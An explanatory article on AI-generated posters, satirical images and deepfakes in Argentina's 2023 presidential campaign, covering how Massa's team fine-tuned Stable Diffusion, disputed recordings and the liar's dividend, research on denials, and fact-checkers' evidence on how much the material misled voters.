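# AI-generated images and deepfakes in Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign

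## The 2023 election and the AI images each campaign made

In the last weeks of Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign, the teams and supporters of the two remaining candidates, Sergio Massa and Javier Milei, put out posters, pictures and videos made with artificial intelligence. Some glorified a candidate, many mocked his rival, and a few imitated real footage. Milei won the runoff on 19 November. The AI images drew attention far outside Argentina, partly because image-making software had only just become cheap and easy to use, and partly because the United States, India and Indonesia were due to vote the following year.

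### The candidates and the three votes

Massa was the economy minister and the candidate of Union for the Homeland, the governing centre-left coalition. Its core is Peronism, the movement that Juan Perón founded in the 1940s and that has dominated much of Argentine politics since. Massa was at an obvious disadvantage because inflation had passed 140 per cent and about 40 per cent of the population lived in poverty. Milei, a libertarian economist who had made his name on television and had sat in Congress only since 2021, ran against the entire political class.

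Argentines voted three times that year. In the open primary of 13 August, when all parties choose their candidates on the same day, Milei took 29.86 per cent, more than anyone else, and Massa 21.43 per cent. Massa then led the first round on 22 October, with 36.78 per cent to Milei's 29.99. La Voz de San Justo's *Finalizó el escrutinio definitivo para Presidente* (2023) gives slightly lower first-round figures, 35.98 and 29.34 per cent, from the National Electoral Chamber, Argentina's highest specialised court for federal elections. Both sets of percentages are based on the same vote counts, 9,853,492 for Massa and 8,034,990 for Milei. The Chamber divided these by all valid votes, which in Argentina include blank ballots, while the higher percentages count only votes for a candidate.

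A candidate wins in the first round with more than 45 per cent of the vote, or with 40 per cent and a lead of over ten points. No candidate met either threshold, so Massa and Milei went on to a runoff. Patricia Bullrich, a conservative former security minister who had come third with 23.8 per cent, endorsed Milei. The official record of Congress, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Diario de Sesiones* (2023), gives the final result as 14,554,560 votes for Milei (55.65 per cent) and 11,598,720 for Massa (44.35 per cent). Much of the AI material that can be dated comes from the four weeks between the two rounds.

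### Generative AI, deepfakes and cheapfakes

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a written instruction, called a prompt. Its models learn patterns from large datasets and generate output that resembles that data, according to *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of AI images in the 2024 American election. A text from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house of Argentina's Congress, uses UNESCO's definition, which stresses that the software creates new content rather than only curating existing web pages.

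A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the branch of machine learning behind the technique, and "fake". A cheapfake is misleading content made without AI, such as a video that has been slowed down or cut, or an invented headline.

Early in the 2023 campaign, Reverso explained the difference between deepfakes and cheapfakes, which it called "manipulated video", in El Litoral's *Qué es un deepfake y en qué se diferencia de un video*. Reverso is an election fact-checking alliance that the Argentine organisation Chequeado coordinates with the news agency AFP. As examples of manipulated video, it cited slowed-down footage that made Bullrich look drunk in the 2019 campaign and Alberto Fernández, then the president, look drunk in 2022.

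Taken literally, the definition of a deepfake covers many images that nobody would mistake for real, such as a picture of Massa as a Roman emperor. Reverso's definition also requires the result to be realistic, which would exclude most of what the two campaigns made.

### How the Massa team made its pictures

Almost everything in print about the Massa team's method comes from one New York Times report of mid-November 2023, which Deccan Herald and other papers reprinted. The Oman Observer kept the headline, *Is Argentina the first AI election?* Moon (2023), in *Argentina’s AI election heralds a new future for politics*, relayed the question to readers of the news site Semafor the day after the report appeared. The account of the workshop below has no second, independent source.

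The campaign's engineers and artists used photographs of Argentina's leading politicians to train their own version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose code and trained model anyone can download. Their version could produce pictures and videos of more than a dozen people, including the candidates, their running mates and their allies, in almost any situation the team asked for.

After that, the team worked much like an advertising agency. Communications staff told the artists what message or emotion an image should convey, such as national unity, family values or fear, according to the New York Times. The artists looked for a film, meme, artistic style or historical moment that would convey it, then wrote a prompt. The campaign posted the finished images on Instagram, and it and its supporters printed dozens of designs as street posters. Such work would previously have taken graphic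 designers days or weeks. The campaign said it mixed Massa's image with pop and meme culture to show that a 78-year-old movement could still appeal to young people.

#### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, named for the way it learns. The training program takes a picture from an enormous set of captioned pictures and adds random speckle, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, receives the speckled picture and its caption and estimates the speckle. The program compares this estimate with the speckle it added, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process a vast number of times.

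To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, like the screen of an untuned television, with no image hidden in it. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times. If the prompt contains the word "lion", the network's estimates lean towards shapes that went with that word in training, so each subtraction leaves something slightly more lion-like. The broad layout settles first, and the fur and eyes come later. To strengthen the prompt's effect, the program usually makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them.

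Stable Diffusion does most of its image generation on a compressed grid with an eighth of the finished picture's width and height. A small face at the back of a crowd covers only a few cells of that grid, which is probably why so many faces in the Massa posters came out deformed.

#### Tying a word to a face

A general image model of 2022 or 2023 had learned from many captioned photographs of Barack Obama, but from far fewer of an Argentine economy minister and fewer still of his allies. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small set of examples, makes up for that shortage.

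The user usually gathers a modest number of photographs of one person, gives them all the same label in their captions, and trains the model on them a little longer. Clothes, background and light change from photograph to photograph, but the face stays the same, so the network learns to associate the label with the face. The model keeps most of what it learned before. The user can then put the label in a prompt with "zombie" or "Indiana Jones", and the program will combine the two. The New York Times report does not specify which method the Massa team used or how many photographs of each politician it needed.

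Because Stable Diffusion is open, the team could also do all this without anyone's permission. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block the names of politicians, but it can't block them in a copy running on someone else's machine.

#### The Klutsis prompt

At least part of one of the team's prompts is public, and it shows how much of a picture the artists specified and how much they left to the model. The prompt is in English and begins with the genre, a "Sovietic Political propaganda poster illustration by Gustav Klutsis". "Sovietic" looks like a Spanish speaker's version of *soviético*. Klutsis was a Latvian artist who made photomontage posters for Stalin's first five-year plan, often with an outsized leader or a raised hand above massed workers. Stalin's police shot him in 1938. His name is shorthand for a palette, a camera angle and a way of arranging crowds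 that would take several sentences to describe.

The subject comes next, "a leader, masssa, standing firmly". The three s's may be a typing error, but it seems more likely that "masssa" was the label the team had attached to Massa's face. This is an inference, because the New York Times printed the spelling without explaining it. People who fine-tune image models often pick a misspelt or invented word because the model already associates ordinary words with other things. "Massa", for example, is also an Italian town, a word for dough and the surname of a Brazilian racing driver.

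The remaining phrases specified that symbols of "unity and power" should fill the surroundings and that the image should convey authority and determination. The wording resembles a communications brief, and unity was one of the themes the staff had asked for.

The poster showed Massa in a shirt with what looked like military medals, pointing at a blue sky, while hundreds of older people in drab clothes looked at him hopefully. The published words of the prompt don't mention medals, a crowd or the sky, so the model presumably added them based on Soviet posters in its training data. It also produced misshapen faces, which the campaign presumably did not want.

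### Massa as hero, Milei as threat

The team's images and videos had two main purposes, and the first was to make a rather staid minister look bold. Besides the Soviet posters, the team made designs based on Obama's 2008 "Hope" poster and a mock cover of The New Yorker. Videos showed Massa as a soldier, a Ghostbuster and Indiana Jones. *How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency* (2023), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context and also run by The Japan Times (2023), identifies the soldier's setting as footage from the war film *1917*. It says Massa was also shown as a Roman emperor and as a boxer knocking out a rival. An article from the technology site Futurism, reposted by the newsletter AIPressRoom, mentions a stranger portrayal of him as the studying girl from a well-known "lo-fi" music stream, and focuses on a picture in which he has a grotesquely swollen thumb.

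*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a survey of real cases from around the world, includes an Argentine candidate whose staff used AI to present him as strong and charismatic. The survey does not name him, but the description fits Massa. Whether such flattering images count as misuse is debatable, since few of them could pass for photographs.

The other purpose was to frighten people about Milei. For Halloween the team turned him and his allies into cartoonish zombies, and Context also found images of them as pirates. Other pieces put him into *A Clockwork Orange* and *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas*, two films about men out of control. The most elaborate piece was a mock film trailer in which Buenos Aires burns, Milei is a villain in a straitjacket and Massa arrives to save the country. The straitjacket matched Massa's own argument in debate, where he raised Milei's psychiatric fitness for office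 several times, according to the Córdoba newspaper La Voz. The team also made a deepfake in which Milei appears to explain a market in human organs.

Much of this appeared on an Instagram account, A.I. for the Homeland, whose name echoes that of Massa's coalition. The New York Times treats it as the campaign's own account for AI content. Context calls it "unofficial" but also reports that Massa's team distributed images through it. When reporters asked about the organ video, Massa's spokesperson defended the post as a clearly labelled joke and did not disown the account. The campaign probably ran the account, and "unofficial" probably means only that it was separate from the candidate's formal channels.

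### What supporters made

Some of the best-known material came from outside the campaign. One image showed Massa on horseback in the style of José de San Martín, the general who led Argentina's war of independence. Octavio Tome, a community organiser who helped create it, explained to the New York Times that "Massa was too stiff." The campaign and its supporters jointly produced the printed posters, so a voter who saw one in the street had little chance of knowing who had made it.

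After a debate in which Massa had questioned Milei's sanity, one of Milei's followers also uploaded a deepfake to YouTube. It alters a scene from the film *Joker* (2019) in which a humiliated comedian shoots the talk-show host who mocked him, putting Milei's face on the comedian and Massa's on the host. The clip turns the charge of madness into a revenge fantasy. La Voz dates it to just after the "second presidential debate", which by the calendar would be the five-candidate debate of 8 October. But the uploader's title, "Balotaje Milei vs Massa (Deepfake)", refers to the runoff (*balotaje*), so the two-man debate of 12 November is the more probable occasion.

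This technique differs from the one used for the Soviet posters. The software replaced the faces and, where needed, the voices in an existing scene, so nobody had to describe one in words. El Litoral explained that the classic method starts with hundreds of images of a person, from which a program learns their expressions; an elaborate result can take weeks, while phone apps make a rough version on the spot. An earlier fake video of Massa taking cocaine used the same kind of face replacement.

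### Milei's lion and the communist Massa

The published record shows less variety in the AI images Milei shared. He posted pictures of Massa as a communist leader, in military dress with one hand raised in salute. The New York Times described the figure as a Chinese communist, and *The Politics of Generative AI*, an item in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, identified the clothes and pose as Mao Zedong's. Milei also shared pictures of himself as a cuddly cartoon lion, the animal he had adopted as his emblem at rallies. In one, AIPressRoom noted, the lion hugs a duck. *Pato*, Spanish for duck, is Patricia Bullrich's nickname, so the picture almost certainly celebrated her endorsement of him.

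These few images circulated widely. The New York Times reported more than 30 million views for the communist and lion pictures together, and Context reported about 3 million for a single picture of Massa as a communist, so the figures can both be right. Neither outlet named the platform or explained what it counted as a view. The 30 million figure is higher than the 27 million ballots cast in the runoff, and it must include repeat views and views from abroad. It measures how widely the pictures circulated and is a poor guide to how many voters saw them.

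How Milei's side made its pictures is unknown. *The Politics of Generative AI* reports that his campaign drew the lion with a custom model based on Stable Diffusion. But it cites the New York Times, which describes only Massa's team using such a model, so the newsletter seems to have swapped the two campaigns. The New York Times says only that Milei's pictures "appear to be" AI images, and Context is just as cautious about the communist portrait. An off-the-shelf generator could have produced a cartoon lion without fine-tuning. Massa's face would have been harder, but by then anyone with a few photographs of him and a decent computer could have trained a model to draw it.

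## The view that AI misled voters and made real recordings easier to deny

Several researchers who followed the campaign from abroad feared that the AI tools used to make posters and film parodies would also be used to mislead voters. Some events in October and November suggested a less obvious danger, that a politician caught on a real recording can call it fake once voters know that convincing fakes exist.

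### What the critics feared

Convincing fakes had long been too expensive and difficult for most campaigns to make, so the danger to elections had stayed largely speculative. Henry Ajder, an expert based in England who has advised governments on AI-generated content, told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by Deccan Herald, that an "absolute explosion" of accessible and powerful tools had "radically changed" that calculation. His argument doesn't depend on the quality of any particular fake, because if fakes cost almost nothing, thousands of people can try and only one attempt has to catch on.

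Argentina's heavy use of AI was "a slippery slope", according to Isabelle Frances-Wright, head of technology and society at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London group that studies internet platforms. She reasoned that AI content already looked very realistic and would look even more so a year later.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was harsher about what had already happened. "Campaigners used AI to deliver deceptive messages to voters," he told Context. He also thought that labels were not enough, because an image can do damage even when viewers can tell it is artificial. That objection would apply to the zombies and the straitjacket as well as to realistic fakes. In his quoted remarks, West did not name any example from Argentina that had fooled people.

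Richard Kuchta, a disinformation researcher at Reset, which works on technology's effects on democracy, made the narrower claim that election misinformation still worked in much the same way but had "massively upscaled in terms of how deceiving it can get". He told Context about a fake recording that appeared on Facebook days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023. In it, a voice that sounded like one candidate's discussed rigging the vote. Fact-checkers eventually dismissed the recording, but Kuchta believed it had already done "a lot of harm".

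Frances-Wright and Kuchta were partly forecasting, and later Argentine elections moved in the direction they predicted. On the eve of the Buenos Aires City vote in May 2025, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's candidate and endorsing Milei's, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025). For that October's legislative elections, Chequeado's *Sexto panorama anti desinformacion de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) describes a series of similar fakes that showed politicians announcing withdrawals or backing another party. Their makers generally took real footage and used AI to change the words and even the gestures. Whether this was already happening in the 2023 campaign depends on a handful of cases.

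### Milei and the market in organs

In the organ-market deepfake that the Massa campaign posted on A.I. for the Homeland, the fabricated Milei invites parents to consider the economic potential of each child's organs and think of the child as "a long-term investment". The campaign wrote in the caption that it had asked an AI to help "Javier explain the business of selling organs". The New York Times reported these details and placed the video among the few creations that "toed the line of disinformation".

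The video came close to that line because Milei's real position was already startling. He had said that a market in organs was philosophically compatible with his libertarian views, and in a 2022 radio interview he had called it just another market. Defending an adult's right to sell a kidney is still very different from valuing children for their organs. The caption identified the video as AI-generated but did not identify which of the ideas were Milei's. Someone who half remembered the interview could have recognised the video as a fake and still come away with a false idea of his views.

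When the New York Times showed Massa the video, he appeared disturbed and said, "I don't agree with that use." If his reaction was sincere, his staff had published an invented speech by his opponent without showing it to him first. The spokesperson defended the post as a labelled joke, and the campaign said more generally that it used AI to entertain and make political points, not to deceive.

Fact-checkers had little to establish about the organ video, since its maker admitted it was fabricated. It is unclear what happened to copies. Anyone could have recorded the video and reposted it without the caption, and no figures for its views or reposts are public. Chequeado's *Reverso 2 Panorama anti desinformacion* (2025) describes a later AI parody of Axel Kicillof, the governor of Buenos Aires province, that carried an AI label on TikTok but that users passed on as real. The report says this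 often happens to humorous material. The fact-checkers pointed out that the lips and teeth were not Kicillof's, and added that such clues might not last. The Kicillof case makes the "labelled joke" defence look weaker, though it is no evidence that anyone took the organ video for a real speech.

### The false cocaine video

No campaign claimed the fake video of Massa taking cocaine, and its maker is unknown. Someone had added Massa's face and voice to existing footage. In it, he appears to say "que rica que está la meme", roughly "how good the *meme* is", with *meme* apparently meaning the drug. La Voz noted that the video matched rumours already circulating about him. The newspaper also thought that anyone could easily discover the fake by looking carefully and scrolling through Twitter for a few minutes.

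Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, also published a check of it on 9 November, ten days before the runoff. CIMPLE Explorer (2023), a database of fact-checks developed at the research institute EURECOM, records the verdict as "not credible". On 10 November Aos Fatos checked a separate item, a still picture of Massa in front of a table with lines of cocaine on it. CIMPLE Explorer records the same verdict for that picture but does not record how it was made, so it may have been an ordinary photomontage.

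The database also lists names that its software found in each article. These include TikTok and Twitter for the video, and WhatsApp, Instagram and Agence France-Presse (AFP) for the still picture. This may mean that the two items spread on different platforms and that AFP had also examined the picture. The evidence is weak, because the software also listed the racing driver Felipe Massa for both articles, apparently in error.

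The video kept circulating after the first fact-check. By 15 November the Portuguese outlet Observador was examining a claim that a video of Massa inhaling white powder had "leaked", according to CIMPLE Explorer, so some people were presenting it as genuine. On the same day, a user of X, formerly Twitter, proposed a note on a post there, calling its video false and linking to an article in the newspaper Perfil about the faked cocaine video. X displays such notes only after enough other users with differing views rate them helpful. Two people rated this one, and its last recorded status in the Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of these notes, was "needs more ratings", so readers of the post probably never saw it.

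So the video spread to at least one other language and was still circulating almost a week after it was first debunked. Nobody measured how many people it deceived. Fact-checkers choose items that are already circulating, so their articles are good evidence that the clip spread but not that people believed it. Some of the people who shared it must have known it was fake and enjoyed it anyway. Others had believed the rumour for years, so the video could hardly have created their opinion, though it could confirm it. To find out how many voters were deceived, a pollster would have had to ask them what they thought of the clip before they heard it was false, and then whether it had changed their vote.

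### Two disputed recordings

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. The term applies only if the recording is real and the denial helps the person who makes it. People often cite two episodes in Argentina as examples, but in each case one of these conditions is in doubt.

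#### Massa after a rally

In the second week of November, a video of Massa looking exhausted after a campaign event spread. His critics said he was on drugs. His supporters answered that the video was a deepfake, but his campaign then confirmed it was real. The New York Times is the only source for this whole sequence.

Notes that users proposed on X on 8 November give some background, though they are anonymous and partisan. In one, in the Birdwatch Archive, a user blamed tiredness and 40-degree heat and complained that a newly elected opposition deputy was presenting Massa as drugged. Another note placed the event in a shed at the same temperature. The location is less clear. The second note linked to a newspaper report about Massa in Santa Fe, while a third placed the footage at a club in Córdoba on 7 November. La Voz's *Massa y Schiaretti las 24 horas de cruces a dias del balotaje* (2023)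 mentions a rally in the Juniors district of Córdoba, but on a Monday, and 7 November was a Tuesday.

Massa's supporters could therefore have truthfully blamed the heat for how he looked, but some falsely claimed that the video was a deepfake. They may have believed this, because the fake cocaine video and the real one of the tired candidate circulated within days of each other and fed the same rumour. Someone who had heard that "the Massa drug video" was a deepfake could easily have applied this to the wrong clip. The episode shows that a real recording could come under suspicion, at least briefly, but not that anyone benefited, because the campaign gave up the excuse. Massa told the New York Times that "it's very easy to hide behind artificial intelligence" when something you said comes out against your wishes.

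#### The audio of Bullrich's adviser

The other episode came in October 2023, before the first round. Tomás Méndez, a media figure whom Bullrich refused to call a journalist, published recordings of a voice said to be that of Carlos Melconian, the economist she had chosen as her future economy minister. The voice offers a woman a job in exchange for sex. Nobody has publicly established whether the voice is Melconian's or whether any such conversation took place.

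Bullrich told Radio Rivadavia that the material consisted of "voices and artificial intelligence", according to the Buenos Aires Times, which could not confirm that the recordings were genuine and unaltered. She told an interviewer, "They can fake voices, alter videos." On 14 October the television host Mirtha Legrand asked Melconian whether the recordings were true or false. He replied that he had no regular lawyer and talked about how little time he had spent in politics. Bullrich then stepped in to say that "we don't know how it was made" and that the smear certainly came from the government's side. El Trece's *Carlos Melconian y Patricia Bullrich hablaron de los audios comprometedores filtrados* (2023) presents this as a denial by both, but Melconian does not deny the recordings in any of his quoted answers. His evasiveness is not an admission that they were genuine either, especially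 since he was on live television.

Massa, a member of the government that Bullrich was blaming, dismissed the recordings as "all rubbish" and praised Melconian as a professional. A columnist in the Buenos Aires Times thought this was astute because Massa had kept the subject in the news by raising it himself.

The same column reports that the person who released the recordings said they belonged to a judicial file. Such a file could resolve much of the dispute, because it might show who made the recordings, when and on what device. Instead the public got claims such as one in a proposed X note of 11 October, in the Birdwatch Archive, that the audio had "passed all the AI tests". That is weak evidence, because automatic detectors make mistakes, particularly with compressed sound, and a test for synthetic speech won't catch a real voice that someone has cut and rearranged. The note also linked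 to an article reporting that Bullrich had told journalists the recordings were edited, which would make them a cheapfake rather than a deepfake.

No forensic finding on the Melconian audio has become public. Argentine courts can order an examination, as one did in a later corruption case over alleged kickbacks at the national disability agency. The agency's former director, Diego Spagnuolo, likewise maintained that leaked recordings were false, and El Día's *La Justicia ordenó peritar los audios que vinculan a Karina Milei* reports that the judge ordered the Gendarmerie, a federal security force, to examine them. Without such an examination, it is impossible to tell whether Bullrich was exploiting public doubt about AI or correctly describing a fake. She could have given the same reply in either case, which is the concern behind the liar's dividend.

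### Does crying "deepfake" work?

The best evidence comes from the United States. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most participants read about it, while 3,467 watched it on video. In four of the five experiments, the researchers then showed some participants an invented statement in which the politician called the story false, and showed others no response. They then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

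The invented statements came in two versions. One stressed that people can no longer tell what is true, and the other blamed political enemies and urged supporters to rally. Bullrich used both, saying that nobody knew where the audio came from and that the government was behind it.

Two of the studies, almost two years apart, directly compared text with video. The figures show how much each statement raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread).

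| Politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Political enemies are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

By the standards of political psychology, 0.2 is a medium effect, and it is large for one short statement. In the 2021 text group, about 44 per cent of those who saw no response said that they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false denial. Even people from the opposing party became less opposed. When the evidence was a video, three of the four tests found no effect, presumably because people trust what they can see.

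That seems to explain why the deepfake story about the tired Massa failed, but the one exception, a 2022 study in which blaming enemies worked against video, took place in conditions similar to Argentina's. Schiff and colleagues ran it just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and only 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent. They suggest both conditions as possible reasons for the result. Argentina in November 2023 also had a bitter runoff and extensive press coverage of AI.

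It is harder to tell how the findings apply to the Melconian case, since none of the experiments used audio. A recording carries more detail than a written report, but sceptical listeners can't check the speaker's face or lips. The scandal also concerned an adviser, while the experiments measured support for the politician who had made the remark. The participants were Americans who answered minutes after reading a statement that no journalist had contradicted.

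One result counts against blaming AI too much. In the study that compared different replies, alleging misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain "I never said that", a difference too small to rule out chance. Politicians could deny things before deepfakes existed, so the new excuse may add little. The researchers also found no general loss of trust in the media when they compared a false denial with silence, although testing a single statement could easily miss damage that might build up over years.

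In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain. Massa's campaign served the same purpose as a fact-checker when it confirmed that the video of him looking tired was real. The Melconian audio received no equivalent confirmation, and Argentines voted in the first round on 22 October without knowing whether it was real.

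## The view that the material was mostly satire and changed little

A less alarmed view of the campaign is that AI gave both sides a faster way to make political cartoons and had little effect on the result. This view is based on the observation that images of zombies, pirates and cuddly lions are unlikely to fool anyone.

Massa's team defended its AI-generated material, saying it was meant to entertain, make political points and reach young voters, not to deceive. Such jokes depend on the audience knowing that they are invented, and viewers are unlikely to have believed that a depiction of Milei as a zombie was real. Massa sounded less sure than his staff. He told the New York Times that AI had shocked him when he first saw what it could do, and he compared it to a horse "that we have to ride but we still don't know its tricks".

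The newspaper mostly agreed with the campaign. Its report, reprinted by Deccan Herald, said that everything the campaigns had shared by then was either labeled as AI or too obviously fake to fool "even the most credulous voters". Context also found most of the images satirical, and thought their makers wanted them to provoke emotion and spread quickly.

Olivia Sohr, a journalist at Chequeado, told Context that most of the false information in the campaign was made-up newspaper headlines and candidate quotations. She thought AI could take disinformation "to a new level", but that for now other methods worked equally well and were cheaper and less sophisticated.

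Sohr's remark about expense and Henry Ajder's point about how accessible the new tools were can both be right, because they were making different comparisons. Ajder was comparing the AI of 2023 with the AI of a few years earlier, while Sohr was comparing it with a fake headline, which takes a few minutes and no special software. Sohr's comparison is more relevant to someone who wants to smear a candidate quickly.

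### Could viewers tell?

*Generative AI Misuse*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, was much more critical of the same material. It listed the Argentine campaign as an example of the "undisclosed use" of AI to build a positive image of a candidate. Its other example was a sheriff in Philadelphia whose consultants had filled her campaign website with invented good news. It said the lack of proper disclosure in all such cases risked misleading people.

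The researchers had no independent evidence about labels, because their only source for the Argentine case was the New York Times report they seem to contradict. The newspaper had written that the items were labelled *or* obviously fabricated, so an unlabelled poster of Massa in Soviet medals is consistent with both accounts. The report mentions a label on the organ-market video, and the name of the Instagram account A.I. for the Homeland indicated how its images were made, but the report mentions no label on the street posters. The researchers were probably right that some items lacked disclosure, and the newspaper was surely right that no voter thought Massa had served in the Red Army.

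The disagreement is about what disclosure is for. A passer-by may not have known that software drew the poster, but a human illustrator could have drawn the same medals and hopeful crowd and left the same flattering impression, and campaigns don't normally have to disclose their illustrators. The researchers argue that unlabelled images gradually make it harder to distinguish genuine portrayals from manufactured ones, even when each image is harmless and breaks none of the tool's rules. A reporter's verdict on a few weeks of posters can't refute a claim about trust over years, but the researchers did not measure the loss of trust.

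The newspaper's verdict applies only to what the campaigns shared, which leaves out the anonymous cocaine video, a fake designed to look real. It is also a journalist's opinion of what other people would believe. Neither the newspaper nor the researchers tested any viewers. A simple test would be to show people the posters and clips without their captions, ask whether AI had made them, and then ask what they now believed about the candidate. The last question is the most important because Darrell West argues that an image can do damage even when people recognise it as artificial.

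Professional fact-checkers agreed with the newspaper. Martinetti, Slipczuk and Sohr (2024), in *Desinformación electoral*, gathered the experience of checkers from seven Latin American countries that had voted in 2023 or 2024. Where deepfakes had appeared, they were mainly satirical and not believable, and the checkers found AI images and videos easy to expose. Audio was much harder because it has no background details to inspect. This is good evidence about the quality of the fakes but weaker evidence about voters, who don't examine a clip the way a fact-checker does. It is also not entirely independent of Sohr's earlier assessment, since she co-wrote the study.

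### Cheaper fakes

AI played no visible part in the falsehoods that Chequeado fact-checked before image generators became widely available. Gamir-Ríos and Tarullo (2022), in *Predominio de las cheapfakes en redes sociales*, studied 201 of its fact-checks from 2020, each about a single false item on social media, and graded the items by the technical skill needed to make them.

| Skill needed | What the maker did | Items | Share |
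|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Wrote a message or shared an existing file | 100 | 49.8% |
| Low | Recorded something on a phone or put text into a simple image | 44 | 21.9% |
| Medium | Edited a photo, video or sound as an amateur, or faked a screenshot | 55 | 27.4% |
| High | Used professional software | 2 | 1.0% |
| Very high | Generated a video with AI | 0 | 0% |

Amateur cheapfakes made up 99 per cent of the items. The two professional items also involved no AI. One was a clip staged by a television channel, in which a clairvoyant "predicted" the pandemic. The other was footage of the Beirut port explosion with a missile added.

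This is only a baseline for 2023. Argentina held no national election in 2020, the pandemic dominated the news, and Stable Diffusion didn't come out until August 2022. Gamir-Ríos and Tarullo also note that fact-checkers see little of what circulates in closed WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Their table counts falsehoods, not the people who saw them, so in principle one widely seen deepfake could have mattered more than fifty screenshots that few people saw.

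No comparable count for 2023 has been found. According to Chequeado's *2023 in review*, Reverso brought together 120 media outlets during that campaign, produced more than 180 pieces and had its fact-checks republished 1,000 times. The review gives no figure for the pieces that dealt with AI. A researcher could still grade Reverso's checks on the scale that Gamir-Ríos and Tarullo used. Until someone does, Sohr's "most" is based on examples and her own extensive experience of the campaign.

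Reverso also made AI videos of its own. With the advertising agency BBDO, it built a web app that let people scan a candidate's face and watch an AI version of the candidate deny falsehoods, including ones about opponents.

The examples of ordinary fakes do support Sohr. Martinetti and colleagues describe an invented tweet in which Victoria Villarruel, Milei's running mate, supposedly wrote that she was sorry for diabetics, "but not with my money". Like the organ-market deepfake, the tweet pushed a libertarian position to a heartless extreme, but it needed only a line of text and a screenshot. Another fake, a cutting from the newspaper Clarín in which Massa proposed charging fees at public universities, took even less effort because it had already circulated in 2013. Some posts claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi had endorsed Massa, and others that he had endorsed Milei. A false claim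 that damaged ballots for Milei would be invalid could have worried voters without attributing any statement to a candidate.

The best-documented case is an altered video of Patricia Bullrich. On 15 September 2023 she posted a 50-second Jewish New Year greeting to her partner, Guillermo Yanco. Someone changed the speed so that she seemed to slur her words, and added the text "Otra vez el escabio", roughly "on the booze again". Raschinsky (2023), who checked the video for Reverso, reported that it had spread on Facebook, X and TikTok. One person who shared it wrote that they had not been exaggerating when they said they didn't want a drunk as president. The checkers found the original with a reverse image search, and Bullrich speaks normally in it.

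Most editing programs can change the speed of a video, including phone apps such as InShot. The slowed-down video of Bullrich relied on an old joke about her, much as the cocaine video relied on rumours about Massa. People had also slowed down videos of her in 2019, and one of the 2020 falsehoods in Gamir-Ríos and Tarullo's sample added guttural noises to a television interview with her. Raschinsky gives no audience figures, so the case shows that such a fake was easy to make, but not that it persuaded more people than a deepfake would have.

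#### From fake screenshots to fake videos

Sohr had said "for now", and her assessment did not hold for long. Chequeado's *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las desinformaciones del 2024* (2025) reports that 11 fact-checking organisations in nine Latin American countries identified 217 falsehoods made with AI in 2024. That is only about 1.6 a month for each organisation, on average. Scams accounted for 26.7 per cent and elections for 23 per cent, mostly the presidential elections in the United States and Venezuela. Because the study collected only AI items, it doesn't show what share of all falsehoods were made with AI.

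Chequeado's *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) gives AI content a "central place" among the falsehoods of Argentina's October 2025 legislative campaign. It contrasts this with earlier years, when AI was less widely used and the videos had more visible flaws. One fake altered the sound of a 2015 campaign advertisement by Mauricio Macri so that he endorsed a rival party. Another showed Jorge Taiana, a Peronist candidate, withdrawing days before the vote, though his teeth changed from frame to frame. Two days before the election, a false advertisement had Milei promising to stop "throwing money away" on pensions and support for disabled people.

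The false Milei advertisement resembles the Villarruel tweet of 2023. Both falsely show a libertarian expressing contempt for people who are ill or disabled, but the tweet was a fake screenshot and the advertisement used AI to fake a speech. Invented statements were already a staple of Argentine disinformation, so AI seems to have changed mainly the medium. A video may be more convincing than a screenshot, especially when it appears hours before voting and leaves little time for a correction.

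People also doubted genuine images. After Milei's party held a rally in the province of Entre Ríos on 28 September 2025, social media users claimed that it had used AI to invent a crowd because it could not fill a room for 40 people. The photographs were real, according to Chequeado's *Segundo panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025). Meanwhile, parties had begun to use AI openly in their advertising. One party broadcast AI-generated "neighbours" of Buenos Aires giving their opinions, and such advertisements make it harder to tell official advertising from a hoax.

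The older methods remained in use. Chequeado's *Sexto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025) describes a rumour that polling stations would supply pens with erasable ink, an edited photograph of a candidate holding a sign in support of Alberto Fernández, and a real picture of Milei with a legislator whom the posts identified as an alleged drug trafficker. These reviews also give no totals, so "central" is the fact-checkers' impression rather than a measured share. Still, Chequeado had played down AI after 2023, which makes its change of mind more credible. That change also supports the sceptics' account of 2023, but gives little reason to expect later campaigns to be as harmless.

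### A margin of three million votes

Milei won the runoff by 2,955,840 votes. Because each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two, Massa would have won if 1,477,921 of Milei's voters, about one in ten, had switched to him. If AI images had instead decided the result by discouraging Massa's supporters from voting, they would have had to keep almost three million of them at home.

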